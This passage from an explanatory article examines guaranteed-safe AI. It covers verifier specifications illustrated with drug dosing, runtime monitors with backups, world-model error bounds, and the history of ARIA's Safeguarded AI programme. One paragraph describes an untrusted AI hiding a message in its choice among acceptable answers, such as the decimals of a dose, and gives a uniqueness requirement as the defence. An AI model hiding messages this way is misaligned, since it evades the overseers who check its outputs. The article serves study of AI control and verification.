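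This is a good answer to the demand for complete data, but it can leave no acceptable dose. Recommending no drug would satisfy the safety specification, so the hospital also needs a specification for effectiveness. Suppose the drug works only at 10 milligrams per litre or more, and patients' kidneys remove between 15% and 50% a day. A dose that adds *d* milligrams per litre each day leads to a concentration of *d*/0.15 in the slowest patients and *d*/0.5 in the fastest. Keeping the slowest at or below 20 requires a *d* of at most 3, while bringing the fastest up to 10 requires at least 5. No fixed dose does both, so a sound verifier must reject all of them.

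If blood tests narrow one patient's range to between 25% and 40%, any *d* from 4 to 5 works. A guarantee therefore doesn't need complete data, but a useful one may still need good data, and someone has to confirm that the blood tests are reliable.

When several answers meet a specification, an untrusted AI could hide a message in its choice among them, for example in the decimals of a recommended dose. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. A rule such as "recommend the lowest permitted dose" would make the answer unique, so the AI could only give that answer or decline.

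Ammann's more ambitious example is screening DNA orders for dangerous viruses. Nobody can simulate an infected body, but a virus has to enter a cell, so it might be enough to check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the order if any pair could let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The check needs a reliable model of how proteins interact, and it wouldn't cover DNA that is dangerous in other ways, such as a gene for a toxin. Ammann accepts that the wider defence system she builds on this check is too hard for current technology.

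### When the model is wrong

Ammann also proposes a monitor that would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup if they diverged. For a patient who starts with no drug in the blood, the kidney model allows a concentration of at most 9.6 after the fourth dose. In the patient whose kidneys remove only 5% a day, it would be 11.1. A daily blood test would reveal the discrepancy four days before the concentration passed 20, in time to stop the drug. This works because the harm builds up slowly and a test can measure it. Monitoring would not prevent a fatal allergic reaction to the first dose.

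The model is also more likely to have been wrong at some point the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% a day, that bound is 97% for a month but only 69% for a year. They suggest approving a system for limited periods, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. But ε has to come from experience with real patients rather than from the proof, so it has the limits of any evidence from samples.

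A model can also predict well but be wrong about what a recommendation would cause. If doctors give high doses only to patients with healthy kidneys, hospital records will show few poisonings at high doses, and a model trained on them may predict that high doses are safe for everyone. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how a loss of visibility affects the car's safety.

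In reply to doubts about modelling, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But models that let an AI find one plan that works might not support a guarantee, which has to cover everything the verifier might approve. The AI's knowledge may also be inside an opaque network, where nobody can audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

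Ammann thinks the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, because specifying safety formally for natural language seems intractable. The approach might suit dosing a well-studied drug, but probably not a system that reads a patient's whole file and gives open-ended advice.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

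The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier, or "gatekeeper".

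The plan has changed considerably. By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann became director. *Safeguarded AI* also sets out the revised plan of May 2026, in which Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

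ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failed attempt to model a physical system. The changes still postpone the test that matters most to the critics. ARIA also acknowledges in the revised plan that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The Cognitive Revolution reported in July 2026 that a proof database was at an early stage, that a long thesis on mathematical world models was due in September, and that usable tools should be ready by the end of 2027. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theoretical projects as closed and others, including one on certifying AI agents,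 as active. ARIA has not reported any physical system operating under such a guarantee.

In December, ARIA used its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to invite proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. ARIA had not yet named the winners of the previous funding round.

### What would settle the dispute

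In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, attackers tried to break into real systems protected by verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that these components withstood the attacks, even on a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked some verified systems through their hardware. For example, a proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored, but repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can change the contents of a neighbouring row.

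ARIA's red team could provide more evidence of this kind, especially if it traced any successful attack to its cause. The specification might have allowed the attack, or an assumption about the hardware or the users might have been false.

Guarantees about medical systems need a trial with patients. Researchers could publish a dosing system's model and specification in advance, along with a claimed failure rate, such as at most one patient in 1,000 exceeding the toxic limit. They would then run the system, under doctors' supervision, in hospitals that had no part in building it. If no patient exceeded the limit in 3,000 independent cases, that would support the claim at 95% confidence.

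The researchers would also have to count how often the backup took over, because a system that hands most patients back to their doctors could meet the limit without being useful. If patients exceeded the limit after the monitor raised an alarm, the backup would need to act sooner. If they exceeded it with no alarm, the model would be missing something important that the monitor couldn't detect, which is what the critics expect.
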